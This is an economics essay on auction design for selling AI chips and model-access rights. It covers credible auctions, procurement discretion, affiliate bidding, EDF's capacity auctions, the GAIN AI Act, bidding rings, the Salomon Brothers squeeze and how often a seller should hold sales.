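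Cryptography offers another way round the trilemma. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction in which each company first submits its bid in a digital envelope that hides the bid and prevents the company from changing it. Once all the envelopes are in, the companies open them and the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price. The operator cannot invent a bid after seeing the others. It could still submit many fake envelopes beforehand and open only the most useful one, so the auction penalises bidders for each envelope they leave unopened.

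The penalty does not always deter fake bids. Chitra and colleagues (2023) report in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* that the design fails if a few bidders might value the item enormously more than the rest, because a fake bid could then earn far more than the penalties cost. This could well be true of AI, where one developer may value a cluster many times more than a typical start-up does. Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022), in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, found a version that works for nearly any range of values but may need more rounds. Chitra and colleagues instead let every bidder broadcast its messages to all the others.

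Posting bids in sealed envelopes on a public noticeboard would also prevent some favouritism. An employee could not leak a bid while nobody could read it, and once the envelopes were open, everyone could check that the highest bid had won. This would not help a company that the seller had refused to admit to the auction.

Most of this theory concerns a single item. Akbarpour and Li extend their analysis to some sales of several items, and Ganesh and Zhang do the same for the digital envelopes, according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026). Both extensions require a matroid, a structure in which accepting the highest bids one at a time always produces the best total. A sale of ten identical lots to companies that each want one meets this condition, but a sale in which a developer wants three linked lots or nothing generally does not. Ganesh and Zhang prove that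 the envelope auction is not credible beyond matroids.

The operator can gain more from fake bids when companies want several lots. In the earlier example with two lots, company A values each at $10 million and company B wants one at $8 million. With honest bids and uniform pricing, A pays $16 million for both. A fake losing bid of just under $10 million would raise that to almost $20 million. Under Vickrey pricing, two such bids would raise A's bill from $8 million to almost $20 million. The operator gains nothing from fake bids under pay-as-bid pricing, but a leaked bid is worth the most under this rule.

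### How discretion works in practice

Governments often have to hold an open auction only for contracts above a certain value. In 2011 Hungary began letting public agencies invite at least three companies of their choice, instead of holding an open auction, when they expected a contract to cost less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) found that many contracts then appeared just below the limit, which suggests officials adjusted the values to avoid auctions.

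Just below the limit, prices were 9 per cent higher relative to the expected value than just above it, and the winners were about 32 per cent less productive. Part of this gap came from corrupt or less competent agencies being more likely to choose the invitation procedure. After correcting for that, Szucs estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 10 to 12 per cent. Agencies were also willing to give up much more contract value to avoid an auction when a company with ties to the governing party was taking part. The later journal version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), reaches the same broad conclusions.

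In Szucs's simulations, the best limit for contracts awarded without an auction was about 6 million forints, well below the actual limit but above zero. Officials who want to avoid an auction have to shrink a contract to fit under the limit. The least efficient buyers do this most, so they end up spending less.

Szucs also cites work by Palguta and Pertold on the Czech Republic, where officials set values just below such limits. The manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to companies that could hide their owners. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied two later changes to the Czech limits for construction. Prices fell when the government reduced officials' discretion, but did not change when the government increased it. Contracts that went to politically connected companies did not improve, so stricter rules seem to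 have worked least well where favouritism was most likely.

Italian officials also kept the values of public works below the limits, but often with good results. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found that this led to fewer bidders but also to shorter projects, fewer delays and smaller cost overruns. The effect on the prices companies offered was mixed. Officials gave repeat contracts to companies with less financial risk. Only appointed officials, not elected ones, kept values below the limits, and results got worse after a reform made the practice less common.

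Discretion may therefore be useful when officials know things about suppliers that bids do not show. A chipmaker may also know which customers finish their data centres on time. But a government buying a road suffers if the builder is late, while a chipmaker that has already been paid may not care whether the chips sit idle. The chipmaker's discretion is therefore less likely to serve the purpose that officials' discretion did in Italy.

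Bunching below the limits would probably also occur in AI, though the percentages probably would not carry over, because the contracts in Hungary were tiny compared with a chip order. If a rule let a chipmaker sell up to 500 chips at a time without an auction, a favoured customer could place twenty orders for 500. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all of a customer's purchases over the year, including those by companies it controls.

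## Sellers with a bidder of their own

Google trains Gemini and uses it in its own search and mail, and Nvidia has invested in cloud companies that buy its chips. If either company held an auction, some bids could come from an affiliate, a bidder that the seller owns or is financially tied to. The seller could favour its affiliate even if it judged every bid correctly.

### Why an affiliate can bid so high

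Suppose a developer auctions a one-year right to deploy its model, and the winner pays its own bid. An outside deployer bids $7 million. The developer's product arm would earn only $6 million from the right, yet it bids $20 million and wins. The product arm records a loss of $14 million, but its parent receives the $20 million, so the payment stays within the group. The group has turned down $7 million from the outsider to keep a right worth $6 million, which leaves it $1 million worse off, whereas an independent company that made the same bid would lose $14 million.

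The group may give up that $1 million in the hope of pushing up the price. Suppose the price now rises until one bidder is left, and the developer knows only that the outsider values the right at somewhere between zero and $10 million. If the product arm drops out at $6 million, the group ends up with $6 million whoever wins. If it stays in until $8 million, the outsider wins a fifth of the time and pays $8 million, and the group makes $6.4 million on average, the highest average it can get.

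The developer could get the same result by keeping its product arm out of the auction, setting a reserve price of $8 million and using the right itself if nobody paid that much. The affiliate's bid therefore works as a reserve price. Such a reserve can still be wasteful, because an outsider who values the right at $7 million loses it to a product arm that makes less from it. But any seller that can use its own goods has a reason to set a high reserve, while a developer with no products would set a reserve of $5 million.

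Rivals are worse off when the group wants to keep them out of its market. Suppose the right would earn an outsider $8 million and the group $6 million, but the outsider's new service would take $3 million of profit from the product arm's existing business. The group will refuse any offer below $9 million, so the outsider loses and customers never get the competing service. Blocking a competitor this way works only if the outsider cannot license an equally good model elsewhere.

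With several lots, an affiliate can also raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a chipmaker with its own cloud business sells ten lots at a uniform price. The cloud business wins four and outsiders win six. The cloud business also makes a losing bid for a fifth lot, which raises the clearing price from $3 million to $4 million. The outsiders pay $6 million more in total, while the extra $4 million from the cloud business goes to its parent. An independent company that won four lots might reduce its demand to lower the price, whereas an affiliate has a reason to exaggerate its demand. The main risk is that the affiliate wins the fifth lot by mistake and its parent misses a sale to an outsider.

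A minority stake creates a different problem. Suppose a chipmaker owns 10 per cent of a cloud company. If the company overpays by $1 million, its other shareholders bear $900,000 of the loss, so they would object unless the chipmaker compensated them, perhaps with a cheap loan. The chipmaker has more reason to let the company win with a low bid. If a lot is worth $10 million to the company, selling it to the company for $6.8 million earns the chipmaker that price plus a tenth of the company's $3.2 million profit, or $7.12 million in total. That is more than the chipmaker would earn by accepting an outsider's bid of $7 million.

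### Comparing the remedies

A ban on affiliate bids is the simplest remedy, but the seller can replace the missing bid with a high reserve price, so the ban also needs a limit on the reserve. The ban can also send the right to the wrong company. If the best outsider would earn only $4 million from the model and the seller's product arm would earn more, the product arm should have it. A developer that runs its own model may not need to win the auction at all, because it could give its products all the computing power they want and auction whatever is left.

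If the seller and the bidder have separate owners, the bidder's owners lose the money it pays. An independent product company would not bid $20 million for something worth $6 million to it. It might still bid to block a competitor, but it would have to pay for that in cash. But breaking up a large developer would take years of litigation or a new law, and the developer would lose whatever it gains from trying out models in its own products. Making a chipmaker sell a minority stake in a bidder would be much easier.

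An independent auctioneer can stop the seller from leaking bids to its affiliate or inventing bids against outsiders. But the auctioneer does not change what the affiliate wants to bid, and would have to accept the $20 million offer because it breaks no rule.

Rules could instead require the seller to offer a fixed share to outsiders in a separate auction. If the chipmaker in the ten-lot example had to sell six lots this way, its cloud business could neither win them nor bid up their price. Somebody would have to choose the share and limit the reserve price, and too large a share would leave chips with companies that had little use for them. Even so, having an independent auctioneer sell a fixed share seems the most practical arrangement for AI, because a regulator would not have to work out why an affiliate bid what it did.

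### EDF's capacity auctions

Électricité de France (EDF), the dominant French power company, spent a decade under a rule of this kind. In 2001 it wanted joint control of EnBW, Germany's fourth-largest electricity company. Regulators saw EnBW as a likely competitor in France, so the merger would have strengthened EDF at home. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 February 2001 declaring a concentration to be compatible* (2001) approved the deal on condition that EDF give competitors access to 6,000 megawatts of generating capacity in France, about 6 per cent of its total there.

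Ausubel and Cramton explain in *Virtual Power Plant Auctions* that EDF continued to own and run its power stations but sold contracts designed to copy their output, known as virtual power plants. For most of the capacity, the buyer paid a monthly price set at auction for the right to draw power, plus a fixed charge, close to the plants' running costs, for the power it took. The auctions began in September 2001 and took place every quarter, with contracts of different lengths on sale at the same time. The auctioneer raised the price of each type of contract until demand no longer exceeded supply.

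Ausubel and Cramton conclude that such auctions helped new companies enter electricity markets and wholesale trading develop. Both had helped design EDF's auctions, so they were not neutral judges. In *An open-access obligation is the best way to enhance competition*, which recommends a similar remedy for a merger of British mobile operators, Cramton adds that EDF kept holding the auctions after its obligation ended and that regulators in several other countries copied them.

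The French energy regulator, CRE, was more guarded. In 2006 it called this kind of programme "an effective remedy" for concentrated production but wanted EDF to double the amount on sale. The Commission had calculated that 6,000 megawatts would let competitors supply about a third of the customers who were then free to choose a supplier. Households would gain that choice in 2007, making the same capacity a much smaller share of the market. CRE also wanted EDF to sell more of the power it generated for its own customers.

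From 2011 France made EDF sell competitors up to about a quarter of its nuclear output at a regulated price, which suggests that the auctions had not opened the market as much as the government wanted. It is hard to say how much the auctions achieved, because France was opening its electricity market to competition while they were running.

A virtual power plant closely resembles hosted access to a model, since the seller runs the equipment and the buyer has a right to its output. But megawatt-hours are interchangeable, and a separate company operates the grid. An AI developer could give outsiders their full share of capacity and still send them slower answers or an older version of the model.

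### The American tests for sales between affiliates

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) deals with the opposite transaction, in which a utility buys power from an affiliate. If an outsider offers power at $50 per megawatt-hour and the utility pays its affiliate $60, the extra $10 stays in the group, and households that cannot change supplier pay it through their bills.

FERC set out the basic approach in a 1991 case involving Boston Edison, in which it asked for evidence that the utility had not favoured its affiliate. Head-to-head competition with outside suppliers could provide it. In a 2004 decision on Allegheny Energy, FERC listed four tests for judging whether that competition was fair:

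| Test | What FERC looks for | What it could mean in a chip auction |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | An open process in which the affiliate has no information advantage | The chipmaker tells every bidder about a new generation of chips on the same day |
| Definition | A clear description of the product that does not favour the affiliate | Lots do not require a cooling system that only the affiliate has |
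| Evaluation | The same published criteria for every bid | The affiliate has to show that its data centre is ready, like everyone else |
| Oversight | An independent third party that designs the process, runs the bidding and evaluates the bids | The auctioneer has no financial interest in any bidder or in the outcome |

These tests cover most of the ways a seller could tilt an auction towards its affiliate, but they do less about the affiliate's own bids. A product arm that offered $20 million for a right worth $6 million could pass all four, because the tests concern how the organiser treats bids, not why a bidder made them. FERC can also refuse to authorise a sale, and no agency has a comparable power over sales of chips or model rights.

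### Rights of first refusal

A seller can also favour an affiliate by giving it a right of first refusal, which lets the affiliate take the goods on the terms another buyer has agreed. This discourages outsiders from making good offers, though it can look harmless because the affiliate pays as much as the outsider offered.

Suppose a batch of chips is worth either $6 million or $10 million to whoever owns it, with equal probability, and only the holder knows which. An outsider bids the average, $8 million. If the batch is worth $10 million, the holder matches the bid and makes $2 million. If it is worth $6 million, the holder lets the outsider have it, and the outsider loses $2 million. The outsider therefore cannot safely bid more than $6 million, and the holder can get the $10 million batches at that price.

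An outsider may stay away even when the holder of a right to match bids knows no more than the outsider does, because preparing a serious bid takes time and money. If the holder will match any attractive offer, the outsider usually gets nothing in return. A developer could hold an auction open to everyone, give its product arm the right to match the winning bid, and then claim that the lack of competing bids proves nobody else was interested.

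### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed giving a right of first refusal over advanced chips to all American buyers. Under the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a chipmaker would need a licence to sell data-centre chips to China or other "countries of concern". To get one, it would have to certify that it had:

1. announced the chips publicly and given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them;
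2. given preference to any American buyer that wanted some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days;
3. no backlog of American orders, and no reason to expect the export to cause one in the next 12 months;
4. not offered foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

During a shortage the third condition would matter most, because a single overdue American order could block the licence. An American company might order chips partly to keep them from a Chinese competitor. The bill requires officials to write rules for requests made in bad faith, but they would struggle to prove a buyer's intent.

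The bill would not have limited favouritism among Americans. If two start-ups had asked for the same chips, the chipmaker would have chosen between them, because the bill forbade officials to select one American buyer over another. The chipmaker would not have had to publish its prices or its customers' names. The bill also exempted chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use, so a company with its own chips could have kept them all. An auction among the American buyers would have limited this favouritism, but the bill did not require one.

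Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American companies were waiting for chips that Nvidia wanted to sell abroad. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months in late 2024. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer. Nvidia replied that selling its older H20 chips to China did not affect its supply of other chips. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted this because both kinds of chip come from the same factories.

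Few AI companies took a public position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that companies that needed Nvidia's chips were afraid to speak, because "They can move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie is a campaigner, and his claim doesn't show that Nvidia has punished anyone, but an auction would remove that fear. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* relayed a report that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill. All three buy large amounts of computing hardware, so they stood to gain from priority over foreign customers.

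Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) made the general case against rights of first refusal, arguing that foreign buyers would know they could lose any deal at the last minute, which would lower the price of American chips. That is probably right, though many of the bill's supporters wanted fewer sales to China anyway. Brookings also called the bill's definition of a backlog ambiguous and noted that electricity was limiting American AI companies more than chips were. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings but reportedly supported the bill.

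American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* raises the most serious objection for small companies. Most advanced chips go to a few large cloud companies, and start-ups mainly lack the money to buy them. A start-up that cannot afford a cluster gains nothing from being offered it before a Chinese company. The same objection applies to an auction without purchase limits or set-asides.

The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House's version omitted it, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had urged senators to drop it. Negotiators left it out in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Banks had also introduced it as a separate bill in November,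 but it has not become law.

The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it began considering exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that its sales will not delay any American order. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers. The cap works like a fixed share, since Americans get at least two thirds of the combined total, but the exporter does not have to offer them each batch first.

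Congress has since turned to stricter controls. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three other chip bills to the new defence bill. One of them, also championed by Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As introduced in April, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would also make officials certify, before licensing other exports, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans. Neither provision would affect how a chipmaker chooses among its American customers.

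## Collusion among bidders and cornering of supply

Buyers can undermine an auction without the seller's help by agreeing not to compete, and this is easier when there are fewer of them. Three cloud companies can settle who gets what in one conversation, and each knows that bidding harder will raise its own bill. Thirty start-ups would find it much harder to organise, and one would probably break the agreement. Since a few large cloud companies buy most advanced chips, a chipmaker that held auctions should expect some collusion. It would also have to watch for buyers who acquired so much of a batch that everyone else had to go through them to get chips.

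### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree to limit competition among themselves. In *Bidding rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) found that a ring's best strategy depends on whether its members can pay one another.

Suppose three companies value a batch of chips at $9 million, $7 million and $6 million, and the reserve price is $5 million. In an auction with rising bids and no collusion, the first company would win at $7 million. If the companies collude but cannot pay one another, they can do no better than all bid the $5 million reserve. If the seller then draws lots, there is a two-in-three chance that the batch goes to one of the two companies that value it less.

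If the members can pay one another, they can hold a private auction first. The first company wins it at $7 million, buys the batch from the seller for $5 million without competition, and splits the other $2 million equally among the three members. The chips go to the company that values them most, and every member gains about $670,000 at the seller's expense.

Any member could cheat by bidding $5.1 million in the real auction, so a stable ring must be able to detect and punish cheating, perhaps in a later sale. It must also keep outsiders away, because the low price would attract them. Large chip buyers might well manage both, because they would meet at every sale and newcomers need years to build large data centres. They could also disguise payments, for instance by renting computing time from one another at generous prices.

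Sellers sometimes permit agreements among bidders. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes how Switzerland let companies combine just before its auction of four mobile licences in November 2000. Within a week the number of bidders fell from nine to four. Each could win only one licence, so all four paid the reserve price, which per person was about a thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised.

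### Low prices without an agreement

Bidders can also keep prices low without agreeing on anything. Wilson (1979), in *Auctions of Shares*, showed that this can happen when bidders offer different prices for different quantities of a good that the seller can split into shares of any size. A sale of many small lots is similar.

Suppose a chipmaker sells ten lots at a uniform price, set by the highest rejected bid, to two companies that value every lot at $10 million. Each company bids $10 million apiece for five lots and nothing for any more. The seller rejects no bids, so the price is zero and each company makes a $50 million profit. To win a sixth lot, a company would have to bid more than $10 million for it. Its rival's fifth bid would then lose and set a price of $10 million for every lot, leaving the company with no profit. Each company's high bids therefore deter the other from seeking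 a sixth lot, and neither company expects to pay what it bids, although the bids look like fierce competition.

Klemperer reports that Britain's electricity regulator suspected generators of this kind of implicit collusion in 1999.

A reserve price of $6 million would rule out any lower price and cut each company's profit in the example to $20 million. The companies could still divide the lots at that price, so the reserve has to be reasonably close to what the chips are worth.

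The seller can also vary the supply. Pavan and LiCalzi (2003), in *Tilting the Supply Schedule to Enhance Competition in Uniform-Price Auctions*, found that offering more as the price rises can make these low-price outcomes harder to sustain. Suppose the chipmaker has 14 lots but announces that it will sell only ten if the price is below $3 million. One company can now bid $3 million for four extra lots, win nine lots at that price and make $63 million, more than the $50 million it made before. It takes no lots from its rival, so the rival's high bids don't raise the price it pays.

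Other solutions change what happens after bidding. Kremer and Nyborg (2004), in *Divisible-Good Auctions*, traced the low prices to the way sellers divide a good when demand exceeds supply. McAdams (2002), in *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction to Eliminate ‘Collusive-Seeming Equilibria’*, found that splitting a small amount of cash among bidders who get less than they asked for would remove the problem. Letting the auctioneer increase the quantity after receiving the bids would also work, but a chipmaker could use that power to favour a particular bidder, so a supply schedule published in advance is safer.

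### The German spectrum auction of 1999

In October 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile spectrum to its four existing operators. The blocks were interchangeable, except that the tenth was 40 per cent larger. Every new bid had to beat the previous one by at least 10 per cent. People expected the bidding to last for days, but it was over after two rounds of bids and a third in which nobody bid. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, give the highest bids, in millions of Deutschmarks per block:

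| Round | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Block 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.36 (Mannesmann) | 40.00 (Mannesmann) | 56.00 (Mannesmann) |
| 2 | 40.01 (T-Mobil) | 40.00 (Mannesmann) | 56.00 (Mannesmann) |
| 3 | No new bids | No new bids | No new bids |

Adding 10 per cent to 36.36 gives almost exactly 40, so Mannesmann's opening bids suggested a deal in which T-Mobil would take the first five blocks at 40 million each and not bid on the rest. A T-Mobil manager denied any agreement but said, according to Klemperer, that the company had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer". The government raised about 416 million marks.

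Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, argue that the result required no collusion, even tacit. Mannesmann and T-Mobil each had about 40 per cent of the market and were short of the same kind of spectrum, so each could estimate what the blocks were worth to the other. The two smaller operators had plenty of spectrum and would drop out at a fairly low price. Mannesmann bid that price at once, which left T-Mobil as its only rival.

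The rest of the argument depends on an activity rule, which stopped a company that had reduced its demand from raising it again. Suppose two companies bid for four lots as the price rises. Each values a first lot at $10 million, a second at $8 million, a third at $5 million and a fourth at $3 million. If both bid honestly, each gives up its third lot at $5 million, wins two lots at that price and makes a profit of $8 million. But suppose one company asks for only two lots from the start. It would keep bidding for both until the price reached $8 million, so the other would have to pay more for a third lot than the $5 million it is worth. Bidding for the third lot would only raise the price of the other company's own two. Both companies therefore ask for two lots immediately, pay nothing and make $18 million each.

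For a simplified version of the German auction, Grimm and colleagues prove that an equal split at the lowest price is the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats and survives occasional bidder mistakes. The proof assumes two identical companies that know each other's values. Large cloud companies may know roughly what chips are worth to one another, but they differ in size and plans, so an equal split would be less obvious. The seller gets the same low price whether or not a court would call the German outcome collusion.

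### An experiment with emission permits

An emission permit allows a company to release a fixed amount of pollution. In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) tested how easily bidders could collude in auctions of these permits. They recruited 324 participants, mostly students, who acted as power companies and kept some of their profits. Half the participants needed twice as many permits per unit of production as the others, as coal plants do compared with gas plants.

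The study compared sealed uniform-price auctions, sealed pay-as-bid auctions and clock auctions (uniform-price auctions in which the price rises in rounds). With 12 bidders whose costs changed between auctions, the formats performed about equally well.

In the next set of sessions there were only six bidders, their costs stayed the same, and they could save permits or trade them after each auction. They also took part in 12 auctions instead of eight. Some groups could use a chat room as well, for two minutes before each sealed auction, or for one minute before a clock auction and 15 seconds between its rounds. The reserve price was $2, and honest bidding would have produced an average price of about $3.60. These are the actual averages:

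| Format | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, uniform price | $3.21 | $2.66 |
| Sealed, pay-as-bid | $3.11 | $2.86 |
| Clock | $2.75 | $2.31 |

The clock auction did worst in both cases. Chat significantly reduced revenue in the clock and uniform-price auctions but not in the pay-as-bid ones. With chat, 38 per cent of clock auctions ended at the reserve price. One participant urged the others to "bid for fewer permits earlier on so we can get permits cheaper". Bidders in a clock auction only have to agree on quantities, whereas bidders in a sealed auction must also coordinate prices.

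Because so many conditions changed together, the experiment cannot show whether fewer bidders, stable costs or trading lowered prices most. But a chip auction might well combine all three. Bidders colluded even though the two groups had different needs, so differences in size among cloud companies may not protect a chipmaker from collusion.

The permits still mostly reached the companies that could use them best, partly because bidders traded afterwards, and the seller lost the most. But after the clock auctions with chat, permits traded for an average of $2.96, 65 cents more than the winners had paid. In a chip sale, members of a ring would gain the same kind of advantage over outsiders that customers at the front of Nvidia's queue have.

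### Salomon Brothers and the 35 per cent limit

Cornering a market means controlling so much of a good that anyone who needs it has to accept the holder's terms. The best-known modern example in government debt involved Salomon Brothers, a large Wall Street dealer, in 1991.

From 1981, the US Treasury refused to sell any bidder more than 35 per cent of an issue. When too many bids tied at the cut-off rate, the Treasury filled the same fraction of each, so a bidder could win more by asking for more than it wanted. In July 1990, after Salomon bid for more than an entire bond issue, the Treasury also limited the amount it would recognise from one bidder at any single interest rate to 35 per cent of the issue.

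Salomon evaded the cap by bidding in customers' names without their permission. According to the Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992), in the auction of five-year notes on 21 February 1991 it bid for 35 per cent of the notes in its own name and another 35 per cent in the name of each of two customers. Bidders at the cut-off got 54 per cent of what they had asked for, so Salomon got about 57 per cent of the issue.

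Officials questioned one of the false bids because the customer was related to another bidder, the dealer S.G. Warburg. They spent weeks considering whether the two should count as one company, without realising that the customer had never bid. Salomon's top executives learned in April that the bid was false but did not promptly tell the government.

In the auction of two-year notes on 22 May, Salomon and its customers ended up with 94 per cent of the issue. Most of the customers' bids were genuine and within the limit. Salomon had inflated one customer's bid by $500 million and failed to report $590 million of notes it had already arranged to buy, but the two amounts together came to only about 9 per cent of the issue. So a few large buyers could have held most of the notes without breaking the rule.

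The corner hurt traders who had followed the common practice of selling notes before the auction and obtaining them later. The day before an auction, the main dealers' sales of notes they did not yet own averaged 40 per cent of what they went on to win for themselves (Simon 1994). Traders who had sold the May notes had to deliver exactly those notes, so they had to buy them at inflated prices or borrow them by lending the owner cash at an interest rate generally one or two percentage points below normal. At 1.5 points below normal, borrowing $1 billion of notes for a month would have cost about $1.25 million in lost interest.

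The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*, filed in June 1992, alleged that Salomon and others had controlled essentially all the notes available for borrowing and agreed to restrict the supply. Salomon paid $290 million, including $100 million to compensate victims, to settle this and other claims, but the antitrust judgment was not an admission of guilt.

The government began requiring customers to confirm in writing any winning bid over $500 million, and officials telephoned some customers. The Treasury also promised to issue more of any security in acute and lasting shortage, whatever the cause. Confirmation exposes false bids, and extra supply eases a shortage even when every bid is genuine.

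### Hoarding chips through front companies

A cloud company could evade a purchase limit by bidding through front companies, much as Salomon bid in its customers' names. Telephoning the bidders would not expose this, because a front company would confirm its bid. The seller would have to find out who was paying and who would use the chips, as with DISH's small partners. The Treasury counted large advance purchases towards its limit, and a chipmaker could similarly count computing time that a bidder had agreed to rent from other winners. But even a perfectly enforced 35 per cent limit would let three companies buy an entire batch.

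The comparison with Salomon is weaker for the squeeze itself. Traders had to deliver one particular note, while a deployer can often use an older chip, rent computing time or buy from another manufacturer. A cloud company that has promised customers a new chip by a certain date is closer to the traders' position. Hoarding chips is also expensive because an idle chip earns nothing, whereas a Treasury note pays interest while its owner withholds it. A company that wanted to keep chips from competitors would therefore probably use them, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary growth.

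A squeeze in chips could last much longer than one in government debt, because a chipmaker cannot expand production quickly, whereas the Treasury can issue more notes whenever it likes. A developer selling model rights could respond to a squeeze more easily by issuing more rights, if it had enough computing power.

### Open or sealed bidding

Open bidding makes it harder for an auctioneer to cheat, but it also lets companies signal to one another through their bids. Klemperer describes an American spectrum auction in 1996–97 in which US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed certain to win. Most bids were in round thousands, so McLeod understood the 378 endings as a warning to stop competing for Rochester, and it did. McLeod then outbid US West in Iowa, so US West never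 had to pay the bids it had used as a threat.

Sealed bids prevent this kind of retaliation during a sale, but companies can still signal beforehand. Burtraw and colleagues report that Telekom Austria announced before a spectrum auction that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks if its five rivals behaved similarly. Bidding stopped after a couple of rounds, and each company won two blocks.

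An auctioneer can also run an open auction but reveal less. In Virginia's 2004 auction of pollution permits, the price rose in rounds and bidders did not know how far demand exceeded supply. One large bidder started cutting its requests in small steps, apparently looking for the point where the auction would stop. Burtraw and colleagues, one of whom helped study that sale, believe the bidder would have ended the auction sooner if it had known the excess. Announcing total demand, as an auctioneer can in Ausubel's auction, helps honest bidders judge the market but also shows a large bidder how small a cut in its request would end the auction.

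Under Ausubel's pricing rule, a bidder gains nothing by reducing its demand on its own, but bidders can still profit by forming a ring. In the earlier example with two lots, company A pays $8 million because it displaces company B's bid. If A paid B $4 million to stay away, A would pay the seller nothing for both lots, and each company would be $4 million better off. Ausubel's auction is therefore better suited to a sale with many independent bidders than to one with a handful of large cloud companies.

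Klemperer suggests an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, which adds a final round of sealed bids to an auction with rising prices. In a chip sale, the open rounds would give companies some idea of the market price. In the sealed round, a company could secretly break an agreement to divide the lots, and its rivals could not retaliate before the sale ended.

The sealed round would still need protection from a dishonest auctioneer. Digital envelopes would provide it, but opening them would let a bidding ring see which member had broken its agreement. An independent auditor could check the bids privately instead, though losing companies would then have to trust the auditor.

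## How often to sell according to theory

Before bidding, a company has to consider when it will get another chance. A seller can settle that in advance with a pacing rule, which can take any of these forms:

- A minimum gap stops the seller from holding another sale until a set time has passed, such as 90 days.
- A maximum quantity caps what the seller may offer in one sale, such as 15,000 chips.
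- Fixed dates tie sales to a published calendar, such as the first Tuesday of each quarter.

With only a minimum gap between auctions, the seller could still wait until a favoured customer had raised its money, which fixed dates would prevent. If the only rule is a maximum quantity per auction, the seller could hold one every day. A three-month gap and a maximum of 15,000 chips per auction together limit sales to about 60,000 a year, and any chips the factory makes beyond that go unsold. A pacing rule also has to cover private deals, or the seller could supply favoured customers between auctions.

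A pacing rule limits how often a developer may sell, not how capable its models may become. The developer could still train the strongest model it can and use it immediately in its own products. A capability limit would let a developer sell any permitted model as often as it liked and to any customer. People propose capability limits for safety, while the case for pacing sales rests mainly on prices, bidding and access.

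### The Coase conjecture

*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) argued that a monopolist selling something that lasts may have no power over its price. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) retells his example of a person who owns all the land in the United States. The owner first sells at a high price to the people who value land most, and is then tempted to cut the price for everyone else. Buyers expect this and wait. Coase conjectured that if the owner could cut prices quickly enough, even the opening price would be close to cost.

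Suppose a developer offers lasting access to a model in two sales, and serving customers costs it nothing. One buyer values access at $10 million and another at $4 million. Once the first buyer has bought, the developer will charge $4 million at the next sale, so the first buyer could gain $6 million by waiting. Let d be the value today of $1 gained at the next sale. Waiting is then worth 6d million dollars today, so the first buyer will pay at most 10 − 6d million dollars now.

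If the sales are a year apart and d is 0.5, the first price is $7 million. With the same rate of impatience but sales one month apart, d is about 0.94 and the first price is about $4.3 million.

| Gap between sales | First price | Seller's revenue | First buyer's gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| One month | 4.3 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| One year | 7.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
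| No second sale | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

(Money is in millions of dollars, and the last three columns are in today's value.)

A forced gap between sales can therefore raise a monopolist's price, because it makes buyers believe that no discount is coming soon. Moving from monthly to yearly sales earns the developer $0.9 million more and costs the first buyer $2.7 million, while the second buyer waits longer. A developer that asks for infrequent sales on grounds of fairness might be seeking the higher price.

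The effect is larger with more sales. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case with 200 periods, a d of 0.99 and buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller that could commit to one price would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25. If it can't commit, it opens at 0.115 and earns 0.058.

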